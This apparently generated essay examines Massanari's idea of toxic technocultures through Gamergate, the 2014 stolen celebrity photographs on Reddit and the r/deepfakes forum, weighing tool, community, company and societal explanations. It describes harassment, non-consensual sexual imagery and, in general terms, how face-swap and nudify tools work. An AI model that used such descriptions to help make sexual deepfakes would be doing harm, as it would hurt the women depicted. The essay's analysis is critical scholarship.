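# Toxic technocultures: how online communities shape the harmful use of a technology, from Reddit to deepfake pornography

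## What a toxic technoculture is, and four explanations for a technology's harms

A toxic technoculture is an online community that combines a shared enthusiasm for technology with harassment of, or disregard for, the people it targets. The media scholar Adrienne Massanari introduced the term in *#Gamergate and The Fappening* (2017; online 2015) to describe two episodes on Reddit in 2014: Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world, and the mass sharing of stolen celebrity photographs. The term also fits the groups that gave deepfake pornography its name, taught people to make it and normalised it, though she was not writing about them. It is hard to determine how much of that harm came from the groups' attitudes, as the term suggests, and how much from the tool, the companies involved or the wider society.

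Reddit consists of topic forums, or subreddits, that users create and moderate. Massanari's definition of a toxic technoculture starts from what scholars call publics, which are loose groups that form around an issue, through an online network or out of a shared feeling. A toxic technoculture also forms around a particular issue or event, but its tactics "often rely heavily on implicit or explicit harassment of others". Its members also tend to hold regressive views on gender, sexual identity and race, and to dislike feminism and multiculturalism.

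Much of the article concerns Reddit, whose design, Massanari argues, helps such cultures grow. She points to karma, the score users earn from one another's votes; the pooling of posts from many subreddits in one feed; the ease of opening an account or a new subreddit; governance that leaves most decisions to volunteer moderators; and the company's policies on offensive content. Her evidence comes from long-term participant observation, which is suited to describing how a culture works but cannot measure any one feature's share of the harm.

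She ties the culture to geek masculinity, a form of male identity in which status comes from technical skill and specialist knowledge. She writes that "to discuss geek and nerd culture is to discuss masculinity", and white masculinity in particular. *Masculinity in two reddit men's communities* (Cousineau, 2021) traces how this identity gained power. The geek of older stereotypes lacked the athletic and physical dominance expected of men. Once computing brought wealth and influence, technical expertise became another way to claim the same standing, but the image of the geek as an underdog remained. On this account, a man can hold power in a technical space and still feel he is defending it against intruders.

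Applying the term "toxic technoculture" to a group that forms around a piece of software extends Massanari's idea. Her article went online before deepfakes had a name, and according to American University's *Leveling Up the Far Right*, it grew into *Gaming Democracy*, her book about far-right politics and its ties to Silicon Valley culture. Gamergate's participants used whatever tools were available against targets they already had. Members of a face-swap forum, by contrast, gather around a tool, and may never contact the women whose faces they use or feel any particular hostility towards them. The definition has to include disregard as well as harassment to cover such a group.

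The word "toxic" needs care too. In *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie object that academics, companies and governments use talk of "health" and "toxicity" to justify removing content while assuming that everyone knows what the words mean. If observers call a group toxic because its members abuse people, explaining the abuse by the group's toxicity is circular. An explanation has to name something more definite, such as what members praise, what they teach newcomers and what they excuse.

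### Deepfakes, and why a known fake still harms

A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a real person made or altered with machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples). Jacobsen and Simpson (2023) note in *The tensions of deepfakes* that observers first saw deepfakes in pornography, usually with a female celebrity's face on another woman's body.

The older method, face-swapping, starts from an existing video. The software trains on many pictures of two people until it can redraw either face from a compact record of pose and expression. It then draws one person's face wherever the other's appeared in the video. This takes a powerful computer and some time, because the software has to learn each new pair of faces. Later image generators don't need a video. A developer trains one large model on an enormous collection of pictures, and the model can then produce new images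 of almost anything. The diffusion models behind products such as Midjourney turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a written description. An adapter, or LoRA, is a small add-on file that tunes such a model to one subject, such as a particular person's likeness. A nudify app is a commercial service that handles the technical steps for the user and turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

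Most of the work of making a deepfake has moved from the user to whoever built the model. The customer of a nudify app therefore has much less reason to look for advice on a forum than someone who wanted a face-swap in the early days.

A sexual deepfake is an AI-generated sexual image or video of an identifiable person, made without that person's consent. Researchers also call it deepfake pornography, SNCII or SNCEI (synthetic non-consensual intimate or explicit imagery) and AIG-NCII (AI-generated non-consensual intimate images). It is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which is making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. So-called revenge pornography, an older form, requires a real intimate picture, but Jacobsen and Simpson point out that a deepfake requires only pictures of a face, so a woman cannot protect herself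 by never posing for intimate pictures.

In most cases, viewers can tell or already know that a video is fake, but it still harms the person it depicts. Jacobsen and Simpson attribute this harm to a loss of control, because other people decide how a woman's body appears and what it seems to do. They retell the case of a British author who felt exposed whenever she left the house, had panic attacks while out running and never learned who had made the images. The performer whose body appears with another woman's face also loses control of her image. Jacobsen and Simpson therefore reject the idea that better detection could solve the problem, since proving every such video fake would do little for either woman.

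### Four explanations

The tool explanation is that abuse follows when tools are cheap and easy to use, because enough people will make sexual deepfakes once anyone can do it in minutes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes open face-swap models and nearly 200 nudify programs that people without technical skill can use. The community explanation emphasizes groups that teach the technique and treat its use as ordinary. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of what sustains the making of these images online, reflects this idea in its title. The company explanation blames the design and rules of the businesses that host the groups or supply the tools, as Massanari did with Reddit.

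According to the wider-society explanation, people use new technology to express an older misogyny. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, treats deepfakes as the fourth era of that violence. In one of its cases, a teacher found fake sexual images of herself on the phone of a student who had also been secretly photographing other teachers, an older offence that needs only a camera. Jacobsen and Simpson draw on the critic Laura Mulvey's 1975 argument that mainstream cinema presents women as passive objects for men to look at. Samantha Cole, the VICE journalist who first reported on deepfakes in depth, also traces them to a long legacy of toxic male culture.

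These explanations are compatible, and they account for different things. Misogyny is too old to explain by itself why fakes multiplied in a particular year. Cheaper tools can explain the timing, but not whose faces people chose. Jacobsen and Simpson cite a 2019 report by the firm Deeptrace in which every target of deepfake pornography was a woman, and they repeat its main explanation, that developers had trained the algorithms only on images of women. That fits some early undressing software better than face-swapping, which works on any face. Even where it holds, it leaves open why people picked those training images.

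Scholars who study the social shaping of technology argue that no invention has a fixed course, and that designers, firms and users help decide what it becomes. Technological determinism, the rival view, holds that the invention comes first and society adjusts. The sociologist Judy Wajcman is a leading figure on the social side, and Marion Mangelsdorf's *Open up the Culture of Masculinity in Computer Technology* calls her book *TechnoFeminism* (2004) a classic. Cousineau quotes Wajcman's view that technology is "both a source and consequence of gender relations", meaning that people build their existing relations into tools, and the tools then help maintain those relations. Cousineau's example is Reddit. Its two young founders let all but the most serious hateful and violent speech stand, and such speech rarely targeted men like them.

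Deepfakes are a clearer example. According to Cole, people in the deepfake subreddits made the simple application that opened the technique to beginners in January 2018. Anyone who attributes the harm to ease of use therefore has to consider the community's role in making the technique easy.

Design still matters when a technology is socially shaped. Simon Copland (2020), in *Reddit quarantined*, borrows a scale on which a product's features can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. Products that might rest on similar mathematics can fall at different points on this scale. A general face-swap program allows someone to make a sexual deepfake, a nudify app encourages this because the app has hardly any other use, and an image generator with a working filter refuses.

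Taken far enough, this way of thinking makes any attempt to divide the blame seem misconceived. Massanari draws on actor-network theory, which treats people, software and rules as parts of a network that all affect one another. On this view, nobody can remove the software to see how much of the culture remains. But it is sometimes possible to find out what happens when one part changes and the others stay roughly the same.

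### Selection, influence and useful comparisons

If a forum's members are unusually callous about sexual deepfakes, callous people may have joined it (selection), or the forum may have made its members callous (influence). Only influence makes the community a cause of its members' attitudes, but a forum can also do harm by giving skills and an audience to people who were already callous.

Influence often takes the form of normalisation, in which a group comes to treat a practice as ordinary and in no need of excuse. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) finds signs of this even in a joke forum with 43,253 users on Voat, a now-defunct imitator of Reddit that took in users after Reddit closed some of its communities. The forum's mean toxicity score rose from about 0.10 in early 2015 to over 0.25 by 2018, while the score of Reddit's equivalent forum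 stayed flat at around 0.13. The Voat forum kept growing and settled at the higher level, which the study interprets as a sign that toxic norms had begun to sustain themselves. The averages alone cannot show whether the old members changed or new ones outnumbered them.

Voting is one way a group teaches its norms. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compared Reddit users who received upvotes with similar users who did not, and found that the upvoted users later broke their community's norms less often. New accounts responded most, and newcomers' later posts became more like the one that had been upvoted. The paper presents this as good news for moderators, and in most subreddits it is. But the effect doesn't depend on the norms being decent, so a forum that upvotes convincing fakes of real women could presumably train its newcomers just as well.

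There is also good evidence for selection. *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024) found that Reddit users who later moved from one kind of hate community to others used more of the language of those other communities from the outset. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) compared members of four hateful subreddits before and after they joined. Their hate speech rose after they became active, including in other parts of Reddit, which points to influence that people carry with them.

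The findings of Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, fit neither explanation neatly. They compared four processes that might keep political subreddits at their distinctive levels of toxicity: like-minded people joining, newcomers learning before they first post, newcomers learning afterwards, and misfits leaving. Learning before the first post mattered most. Newcomers' first comments were already close to the local level of toxicity and differed from what the same people wrote elsewhere, while their behaviour in other political subreddits did not change. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Regulars of an alt-right community, among the most toxic in that study, behaved differently when they posted elsewhere, and regulars of two left-wing communities became more toxic elsewhere.

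One study finds that hatred spreads outwards from the group, and another finds that conduct stays local. The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers chose to study, since a subreddit devoted to hatred differs from a rude political one. Another difficulty is that people often read a forum for weeks before they post, so a researcher who dates joining from the first post will mistake some of the forum's influence for a trait the person already had. The early use of hate vocabulary in *The Peripatetic Hater* could reflect this error, and the radicalisation study notes the same problem with its own members. These studies also measure language, whereas making a sexual deepfake takes both skill and willingness, and a group can supply both.

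Three kinds of comparison could separate a community's effect on deepfake abuse from the tool's. Researchers can compare places that have different norms but use the same software. If people abuse it far more in one place than in another, the software alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers can also follow the same people before and after they join a community, ideally with a record of when they began reading it. Finally, they can measure activity before and after a site bans, or "deplatforms", a community.

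A ban is often not a clean test of these explanations, as Copland's study of a milder measure shows. In September 2018 Reddit quarantined two misogynist subreddits by removing them from search and recommendations and putting a warning page in front of them. Activity in both fell by about half. Copland used a dictionary of 1,168 terms to count misogynistic language in the two months on either side of the quarantine, and found little or no change among those who stayed. Many users urged others to leave for forums outside Reddit's control. Copland could not follow them there, so he could not tell how much of the fall was a real decline and how much was displacement, where the same activity moves elsewhere.

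Improving tools also make it hard to judge the effect of closing a deepfake forum. If sexual deepfakes keep multiplying after the closure, the old members may have regrouped elsewhere, or new people may have started making them with easier software. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting deepfakes. They have to find out who made the later images and where those people learned to do it.

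## Reddit in 2014: Gamergate and the stolen celebrity photographs

Massanari's concept of toxic technocultures draws on two episodes that began in August 2014 and took place partly on Reddit. Gamergate's participants were angry with particular women, but most visitors to the subreddit known as The Fappening, whose name combines slang for masturbation with the title of a film, seem to have wanted only the stolen photographs. An explanation of both episodes therefore has to account for indifference to the women as well as anger at them.

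### Gamergate

In August 2014, a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoë Quinn published a blog post accusing Quinn of sleeping with a journalist in return for good reviews of *Depression Quest*, a free game about depression. The journalist had never reviewed the game. According to *Book Review* (Condis, 2025), an essay on Massanari's later work, the former boyfriend planted the post on several gaming forums, where it began to spread.

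Members of 4chan, an anonymous message board, passed the gossip on under various hashtags. *Building Dark Patterns into Platforms*, a study of how the campaign used Twitter, dates the campaign's real growth to when the actor Adam Baldwin shared a video about Quinn with the hashtag #GamerGate. Baldwin's many followers saw it, and the press then reported that an actor had taken an interest in the rumours. Over the next month, accusations against other women spread in the same way, from other well-known commentators to their followers and then to the press.

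Quinn and Quinn's defenders received death and rape threats. Later targets included the feminist critic Anita Sarkeesian, the developers Brianna Wu and Phil Fish, and the actress Felicia Day. In October Sarkeesian cancelled a talk at a university in Utah after someone emailed a threat of a mass shooting there. Condis also lists a game in which players could beat up Sarkeesian, but the article cited for it came out in May 2014, so at least some of the abuse began before Gamergate.

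Participants said they were defending creative freedom and honest journalism. A statement in their shared online archive said that developers should "feel free to make what they like" and that the gaming press should inform buyers without pressing its own politics on them. It also ruled out negotiation until the other side had admitted, unconditionally and irreversibly, that it was wrong. Nobody could have met that demand, because the campaign had no leaders who could accept an apology and its list of opponents kept growing. *Building Dark Patterns into Platforms* argues that this trapped some of the participants too, since those who had joined to reform games journalism had no way to agree on a reform.

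The same study sorted 100 tweets from a single day in November 2014. It counted 38 that criticised someone, 22 that kept up the group's spirits with things like memes and music videos, and 21 that discussed tactics or gave instructions. Gamergate itself was the most common target of criticism, because its opponents used the hashtag too. The number of tweets is therefore a poor guide to the campaign's size. The sample is too small to show how typical these tweets were, but it does show participants putting a good deal of effort into teaching and encouraging one another as well as attacking others.

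### The stolen photographs

On 31 August 2014, someone posted to 4chan a collection of private sexual photographs of famous women. Thieves had taken most of them from online storage accounts, often after tricking the owners into giving up their passwords with emails made to look like they came from Apple or Google. The pictures had already been circulating privately for at least a couple of weeks. More batches followed, and by late October the total was nearly 500 pictures and videos of over 100 women.

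A Reddit user set up a subreddit for the pictures within hours, and it gained more than 100,000 followers in a day. The subreddit lasted less than a week, but the law firm Vorys, in *Reddit 'Rarely' Removes Defamation, Other Harmful or Offensive Content*, repeats a Forbes figure of over 250 million views, which can include many visits by the same person.

The creator of the Fappening subreddit denied having meant to run the internet's main store of celebrity leaks. "I created it because I liked the name," he said in remarks reported in KpopStarz's *The 'Fappening' Reddit Page Creator Speaks Out* (2014), adding that he had expected a decent-sized community with moderators he had picked himself. He said nothing there about the women, but he did object that a newspaper had invaded his privacy by looking through his past posts. His attitude was closer to disregard than hostility. He understood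 what it is like to lose control of personal information, but he seems not to have connected it with the people in the photographs.

Reddit staff quickly removed pictures of one woman who said they dated from before she turned 18, and threatened to ban anyone who reposted them. According to The Register (2014), the subreddit itself stayed up until late on Saturday 6 September, six days after the leak. In a blog post that day, "Every Man Is Responsible For His Own Soul", Reddit's chief executive, Yishan Wong, deplored the theft but defended users' right to choose between good and evil. Eric Geller's Daily Dot report on the closure quoted Wong's observation that American law did not prohibit linking to stolen material.

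Wong soon explained that users had been reposting pictures Reddit had already taken down after valid copyright complaints, and that spammers had been posting links to sites that earned money from clicks or spread malware. Wong said Reddit had closed the subreddit "for those reasons only". VentureBeat's *Reddit bans sub community responsible for spreading leaked celebrity photos* reported that the company was unlikely to change its practices.

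American courts later sent five of the men who broke into accounts to prison, with sentences from eight months to about three years. Prosecutors did not accuse at least two of them of posting or selling any pictures. The actress Jennifer Lawrence, one of the victims, called the leak a sex crime and said that everyone who looked at the pictures shared in it, but the law did not reach the many people who viewed them.

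### How Reddit's design helped

Massanari blames five features of Reddit's design and policies, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

Karma gave people a reason to post. Votes also decide the order of posts, so a popular one moves up and may reach the site's front page. A *Book Review* of Massanari's longer study of Reddit, *Participatory Culture, Community, and Play* (2015), describes how some users post whatever will earn points, and how others scorn them if the material is stale. A newly stolen photograph suited this system because it was fresh, thousands of people wanted it, and the first person to post it could expect votes. The woman in the photograph had little influence over its ranking, since she could cast at most one downvote. Among Gamergate's supporters, votes could lift an attack on a critic and bury a doubter's comment, so a newcomer would see more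 agreement than there was.

The second feature is aggregation. Reddit pools posts from many subreddits into one feed, so the votes of a few enthusiasts can put a post in front of people who have never heard of their group. This probably helped the photographs subreddit grow so fast, as did the press, which told readers where to find the pictures each time it reported on the scandal. The available figures don't show how many visitors came from each source, so aggregation is one of the harder parts of the argument to check.

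The evidence is much clearer that the ease of creating accounts and subreddits mattered. Reddit banned a second subreddit with a nearly identical name on the same day as the first. Twelve days later Vincent (2014), in *'The Fappening Reborn'*, found several others still collecting and sharing the banned pictures. Users could replace a subreddit in a few minutes, while each ban took up staff time. Gamergate also relied on accounts that were easy to replace, although the best evidence comes from Twitter. Its instructions for newcomers dealt at length with staying anonymous before they explained whom to follow and what to repeat. Participants lost very little if they lost an account, whereas their targets used their real names and had careers tied to those names.

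Whoever creates a subreddit chooses its first volunteer moderators, so the man who set up the photographs subreddit because he liked its name became responsible for its standards. Two years earlier, Reddit's moderators had shown that they could enforce a norm they cared about. HuffPost UK's *Reddit CEO Yishan Wong Defends Site's 'Free Speech'* reports that after the website Gawker published the real name of a man who moderated some of Reddit's most objectionable subreddits, moderators across the site blocked links to Gawker. Reddit's rules forbade revealing a user's identity, on the grounds that it led to harassment. So both the company and its volunteers already accepted that exposing private information could do serious harm, but in 2014 they were slow to apply this idea to women who were not Reddit users.

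The last feature is the company's stated neutrality on offensive content. In the September blog post, Reddit described itself as "the government of a new type of community", one that would leave moral choices to its citizens. The journalist T.C. Sottek, quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Is Reddit Run By Angry Warlords?*, replied that any reasonable person would want to overthrow such a government. The claim to neutrality was also inaccurate, because Reddit enforced rules about copyright, spam, users' anonymity and images of minors, each of which protected somebody. An adult woman whose private pictures were posted on the site could claim copyright if she had taken them herself, but Reddit had no rule against posting them without her consent.

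In a later post, quoted in eTeknix's *Former reddit CEO Prepares Users For the Great Purge*, Wong recalled that he had formalised the free-speech policy when the argument was about creepy but legal pictures of women in public places. By his account, Reddit wrote the policy for a milder problem and kept to it when a much worse one arose. This makes the company seem less ideological than the blog post does, but not much more careful.

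### What the evidence can support

Massanari began studying Reddit in 2011, as both a member and a researcher, and her fieldwork for the book ran until 2014. She knew how votes, jargon and in-jokes worked on the site before either scandal, so she did not have to infer its culture from the worst things that happened there. Long participation also lets a researcher recognise irony that a word-counting program would miss.

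Her use of actor-network theory, which covers software and rules as well as people, brings in features that a study of members' attitudes would leave out. But it doesn't rank the five features by importance. None of them changed much during the episodes, so we can't compare what happened before and after a change. Her description would be consistent with karma mattering a great deal and moderation hardly at all. The copycat subreddits come closest to a test, but they test only one feature.

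Salter (2018), in *From geek masculinity to Gamergate*, argues that explanations of online abuse tend to focus on either culture or technology, and so miss how platforms both make harassment easier and make it seem reasonable. His central idea is technological rationality, a term the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse used for the habit of judging actions by their technical efficiency without asking what they are for. Geek masculinity rests on technical mastery, so men who value it may come to treat a quarrel with a woman as a system to beat. Salter finds a related way of thinking in how companies design and run their platforms.

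In 2014, Gamergate's organisers and Reddit were each solving a practical problem, and the harm to women was not part of either problem. The organisers wrote numbered instructions for setting up a campaign account and kept them on a site built for sharing computer code. Reddit said it closed the subreddit for the stolen photographs because of reposts and spam.

Salter's idea also implies that remedies aimed at single features will leave the abuse in place. The copycat subreddits fit this prediction, but they could also have appeared simply because Reddit had banned a page and not the practice. Technological rationality fits Gamergate's methods better than its motives. The participants' own statement is full of moral language about wrongdoing and who must admit to it, which suggests that they were still thinking about ends.

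Goldsworthy, a former 4chan user who was assigned Salter's article in a cybercrime course, complains on a personal blog that social scientists misdescribe this subculture and that few of their colleagues know enough to contradict them. The complaint does not refute any particular claim, and it has less force against Massanari, who was a member of Reddit for years.

### Does the concept explain anything?

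The word "toxic" explains nothing by itself because, as already discussed, the explanation is circular. Massanari's five features would help explain these cases under any name, because they suggest what a company could change and what effect the change should have. "Toxic" adds a judgement that most readers will share in these two cases, but it can also hide differences between groups that behave badly for different reasons.

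*The sociology of networked harassment* (Carrigan, 2021) describes how some people harass others because they believe they are punishing an offence. In its example, a tweet about a graduation ceremony expressed a norm that most people in its author's network accepted. Newspapers then carried the tweet to other networks, whose members thought it broke one of their own norms, and hundreds of misogynistic messages followed over a couple of weeks. Much of Gamergate fits this pattern, with Baldwin and the press spreading the story as the newspapers did. The photographs subreddit doesn't fit it, because its stated purpose was to collect leaked pictures and it made no accusation against the women in them.

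The photographs subreddit also fits the "technoculture" half of Massanari's term rather loosely. Its followers shared an interest in pictures, not in a technology, and only the thieves needed technical skill. The subreddit also reached 100,000 followers too quickly to have taught most of them anything. They must have arrived already willing to look, which points to selection or to attitudes common well outside Reddit. "Technoculture" makes more sense as a description of Reddit as a whole, where Massanari found that insiders used specialist knowledge and obscure jargon to show women and minorities that they were unwelcome.

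A label for a whole group can also obscure what its members get from it. People can be kind to each other within a group while being cruel to outsiders. Maloney et al. (2022) found vulnerable men confiding in strangers on 4chan, a board notorious for its cruelty, and called this a seeming paradox. The encouraging tweets in the Gamergate sample may well have helped the campaign last by making it pleasant to belong to.

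Massanari's explanation is harder to apply outside Reddit. The photographs first appeared on 4chan and spread through several other sites. Gamergate used Twitter, YouTube and message boards alongside Reddit, and continued after some forums banned it. Reddit's specific features therefore cannot have been necessary for either episode, although close equivalents may have been. A retweet rewards a post and spreads it, much as an upvote does, and a new Twitter account is as easy to create as a new Reddit one.

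*Men Who Love Bukowski* extends the term to heterosexual dating sites, to explain why men who seem egalitarian offline present a more traditional masculinity in their profiles. Dating sites have no karma or volunteer moderators, so the term still identifies a problem with masculinity there but loses most of its explanation of how a site's design contributes to it. An alternative account summarised on snurb.info describes Gamergate as a "parasitic public", a group that works to weaken the influence of people who are trying to widen public debate. This definition has the advantage of being based on what a group does to others, so it doesn't depend on any one site's design. It fits Gamergate but not the photographs subreddit, which had no such political aim.

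Massanari's more recent book, *Gaming Democracy* (2024), partly answers the objection about Reddit by moving from one site's features to beliefs that she thinks many technology companies share. In *New book*, her announcement of it, Massanari blames Silicon Valley's faith in meritocracy and its free speech absolutism, which companies have built into social media. Condis explains that social media resembles a game because platforms score what people say and turn conversation into a contest for attention, and that a playful tone lets serious political messages pass as jokes. The book follows this pattern from Gamergate to the QAnon conspiracy theory and a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump.

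This version can account for similar behaviour on sites with different designs, but it is harder to test. A company can switch off karma and see whether behaviour changes, whereas nobody can rerun Silicon Valley's history without its belief in merit. And if the same beliefs shaped all the large platforms, they cannot explain why abuse was worse on some than on others.

Reddit's design also served harmless communities. Cousineau observes that the ease of forming groups there has helped fan fiction writers and bird watchers as well as male supremacists. The *Book Review* of Massanari's 2015 study finds altruism and activism in it alongside the hostility, and describes a feminist subreddit that used the site's own tools to separate itself from the dominant culture. Gamergate's opponents had a subreddit as well. The design alone is therefore not enough to produce a toxic technoculture. A weaker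 version of Massanari's claim still holds, which is that the site amplified whatever a group already valued and the company declined to treat harassing groups differently from harmless ones.

Reddit gave up part of that neutrality in 2015, when it banned sexual images posted without the subject's consent. Critics had accused it of running a two-tier system, and Naked Security's *Not just celebrity nude photos, Reddit bans all "involuntary porn"* welcomed a rule that also let people who were not famous ask for a picture's removal. A woman still had to find the picture before she could ask Reddit to remove it. Reddit also kept its karma system, pooled feed and volunteer moderators.

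## r/deepfakes: the forum that named the technology, 2017 to 2018

When Reddit banned sexual images posted without consent in 2015, it left open a subreddit called CelebFakes, whose members had spent about four years pasting famous women's faces onto pornographic photographs. In late 2017, a user there called "deepfakes" began posting videos in which he had used machine learning to put actresses' faces on pornographic performers. They made the forum's edited photographs look crude. Within about three months, his username had become the ordinary word for such videos, a subreddit devoted to them had gained some 90,000 subscribers, and Reddit had closed both that subreddit and CelebFakes.

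### From a hobby to a ban

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, tracked the user down and published the first detailed report on 11 December 2017. Accounts differ on who started the separate subreddit, r/deepfakes, and when. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), his fans set it up in the weeks after Motherboard found him. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates it to 2 November, and The Register's *FYI* (2018) names the user himself as its founder. If Vice is right, the press had publicised the videos before the forum existed.

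In January another user, "deepfakeapp", released FakeApp on the subreddit with instructions. The free program let people make the videos without writing code. The developer told The Register that it was meant for people who "don't necessarily have a tech background", and accepted that some of them would abuse it. Making a video still took a suitable graphics card, many photographs and several hours of computing. Even so, Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos* repeats a figure of more than 100,000 downloads within weeks.

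The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that the subreddit had 15,000 members. Two weeks later it had nearly 90,000. Motherboard had reported on FakeApp on 24 January, and many other outlets followed. Most people therefore got the program and the publicity at nearly the same time, so the membership figures can't show how much of the growth came from each. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) quotes a member of a later forum who credited the press with bringing in 100,000 people.

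Other companies acted before Reddit did. By 31 January Gfycat was deleting the videos, many of which it hosted as short clips that members linked to. Discord closed chat rooms devoted to deepfakes, and Twitter announced a ban. Some members thought Reddit would leave them alone because the videos were stored on other companies' servers. On 7 February Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography to include "depictions that have been faked" and removed r/deepfakes the same day. It also removed CelebFakes and a similar forum about YouTube personalities, both years older than the new technique. Reddit left open forums for non-sexual face-swaps and one about FakeApp itself, so the ban did not cover other uses of the software or discussion of it.

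### What the archive contains

Timmerman and colleagues collected what remained of r/deepfakes from 14 December 2017 to 7 February 2018. One of them read the opening posts of 1,256 threads and sorted them by subject.

| Subject | Threads | Share of threads | Average comments | Average upvotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical help | 618 | 49.2% | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Requests for content | 221 | 17.6% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
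| General discussion | 143 | 11.4% | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| Sharing finished work | 53 | 4.2% | 8.8 | 21.6 |
| The forum itself | 52 | 4.1% | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| Sharing source material | 40 | 3.2% | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| Unclear | 129 | 10.3% | 3.2 | 6.3 |

The general discussions included 27 threads about ethics, which drew an average of 31.1 comments each, roughly four times the forum-wide average. Together they received about 840 comments, nearly as many as all 221 request threads. We know little about what members said in them, because Timmerman and colleagues judged the archive too fragmentary for a study of opinions. A long thread could have been a real argument or many members attacking one critic.

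The archive has the text of comments only up to mid-January. For later threads it has the number of comments but not their text, so it is weakest for the weeks when FakeApp spread and membership multiplied. An unknown number of posts disappeared before anyone could save them. I expect finished videos disappeared more often than questions about software errors. If so, 4.2% understates how much of the forum was people showing off their work.

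The archive also records only people who posted, about 1,500 accounts, so most of the 90,000 subscribers probably came to watch. About half of the conversation was technical help, but that may be weak evidence of why the audience was there.

### How an experiment became a common practice

The forum gave the practice its name, "deepfakes", which combines "deep learning", the kind of machine learning involved, with "fakes". By late January, Complex (2018) was reporting that members used the word for the videos themselves. It refers to the method and doesn't suggest sex or the women involved. It also covered the jokes that members made with the same software, such as clips of Nicolas Cage in films he never appeared in. Newcomers could search for the term and journalists could use it in headlines.

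According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, the original user also published his neural network, and other programmers used it to develop several free face-swapping programs. FakeApp then allowed people who could not have used the original code to apply the technique.

Members gave free help to anyone who got stuck. In an essay for Vice, Samantha Cole writes that anyone with a powerful enough computer and "a high tolerance for failure" could make a video. The forum made failure easier to bear, because people posted botched attempts for others to learn from and experienced members took beginners through each problem. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such communities as an "entry point" for new users and counts r/deepfakes among the earliest.

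This teaching required little loyalty to the group. Timmerman and colleagues found that 95% of users posted ten times or fewer, and that 93.6% of those who started threads kept to one subject. The typical participant seems to have asked for something a few times and left. This pattern fits a forum that supplied skills to people who already wanted them better than one that slowly changed its members' values, although silent readers may have absorbed more than they showed.

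Users who couldn't make a video themselves could ask someone else to. One request in the archive opens with "Any Smart Dudes" and complains of a "serious lack" of a particular singer. The poster flatters the makers as clever and male, which is consistent with geek masculinity, and treats the singer as an item missing from a collection. Only 14 posts offered to pay for a video, so approval and curiosity probably motivated most makers more than money did.

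Requests soon extended to women who weren't famous. IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* quotes a Reddit user who wanted to make a video of an ex-girlfriend and had plenty of photographs of her. Someone in a chat room described collecting hundreds of pictures from a classmate's social media accounts.

Threads sharing finished work averaged 21.6 upvotes, about six times as many as technical questions. Downvotes could also hide objections. A commenter on Quiplash's *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do* (2018), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, described reading an r/deepfakes post that asked how to make a fake of a crush. Only one reply suggested that this might be a bad idea, and members had downvoted it until it no longer appeared. This is one visitor's account of one thread, but it is a clear example of normalisation.

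Members described what they were doing as technical play. One denied any malicious intent and wrote, "We are painting with revolutionary, experimental technology," in a defence quoted in The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018). The original user told Cole he was "just a programmer". When she asked whether his hobby might hurt people, he replied that any technology could, and that it was no bad thing for "more average people to engage in machine learning research".

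Cole found the same attitude in the forums. Members discussed real women in terms of datasets and training times, between casual criticisms of one another's results. Salter's idea of technological rationality fitted Gamergate's methods better than its motives, but it fits both the methods and the motives of r/deepfakes. Gamergate's participants accused women of wrongdoing, whereas members of r/deepfakes considered a video a failure if the face was blurred and did not consider whether the woman had agreed to it.

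According to BBC News' *Reddit bans deepfake porn videos*, some members became worried in the forum's last days that others were using the faces of children under 16. They may have wanted to protect children, the forum from closure, or both. Either way, they understood that a video could be unacceptable because of whose face it used, but most of them did not apply the same reasoning to adult women.

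Cole spoke to some of those women. A minor YouTube celebrity, close to tears, said she had learned of a video of herself when her middle-school-age viewers asked if it was really her. A pornographic performer objected that people were stealing and abusing the work of women trying to earn a living. Cole traces the members' indifference to male-dominated parts of the internet, where men "feed off one another" and nobody challenges their sense of entitlement to women's bodies.

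Her account explains why the faces were overwhelmingly women's and why makers seldom thought of asking permission. It is weaker evidence of the forum's own influence. CelebFakes had catered to the same entitlement for years and supplied the first audience for the videos, so many members probably brought the attitude with them. General indifference also doesn't explain the 27 crowded threads about ethics, unless most of the comments in them were excuses.

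### Deepfakes as fan works

Two researchers instead compare deepfakes with the things fans make about people and characters they admire. In *Reading out of context*, Popova compares them with stolen nude photographs like those of 2014, erotic fan fiction about real celebrities, and "manips", in which fans combine an actor's face with another body, usually to depict a character the actor plays. Popova argues that deepfake makers, unlike people who seek out stolen photographs, have little interest in the private woman behind the public image. They take her face from interviews and other public appearances and add none of the character or story that fan fiction supplies.

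On this reading, deepfakes belong to a small "community of practice" whose members know that the videos are fake and try to keep them in context. Some makers added watermarks or put "Not" before the celebrity's name in the title. Popova found such titles more often on an outside video site, where strangers might come across the clips, than on the makers' own forum. This is good evidence that these makers weren't trying to fool anyone. It also helps explain why viewers' comments focused on technical quality.

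The evidence comes from two successor sites, though, and "small" is a poor description of r/deepfakes, since anyone could read it and it had tens of thousands of subscribers. Keeping the videos in context also failed in at least one important case, when the YouTube celebrity's young viewers found the video of her.

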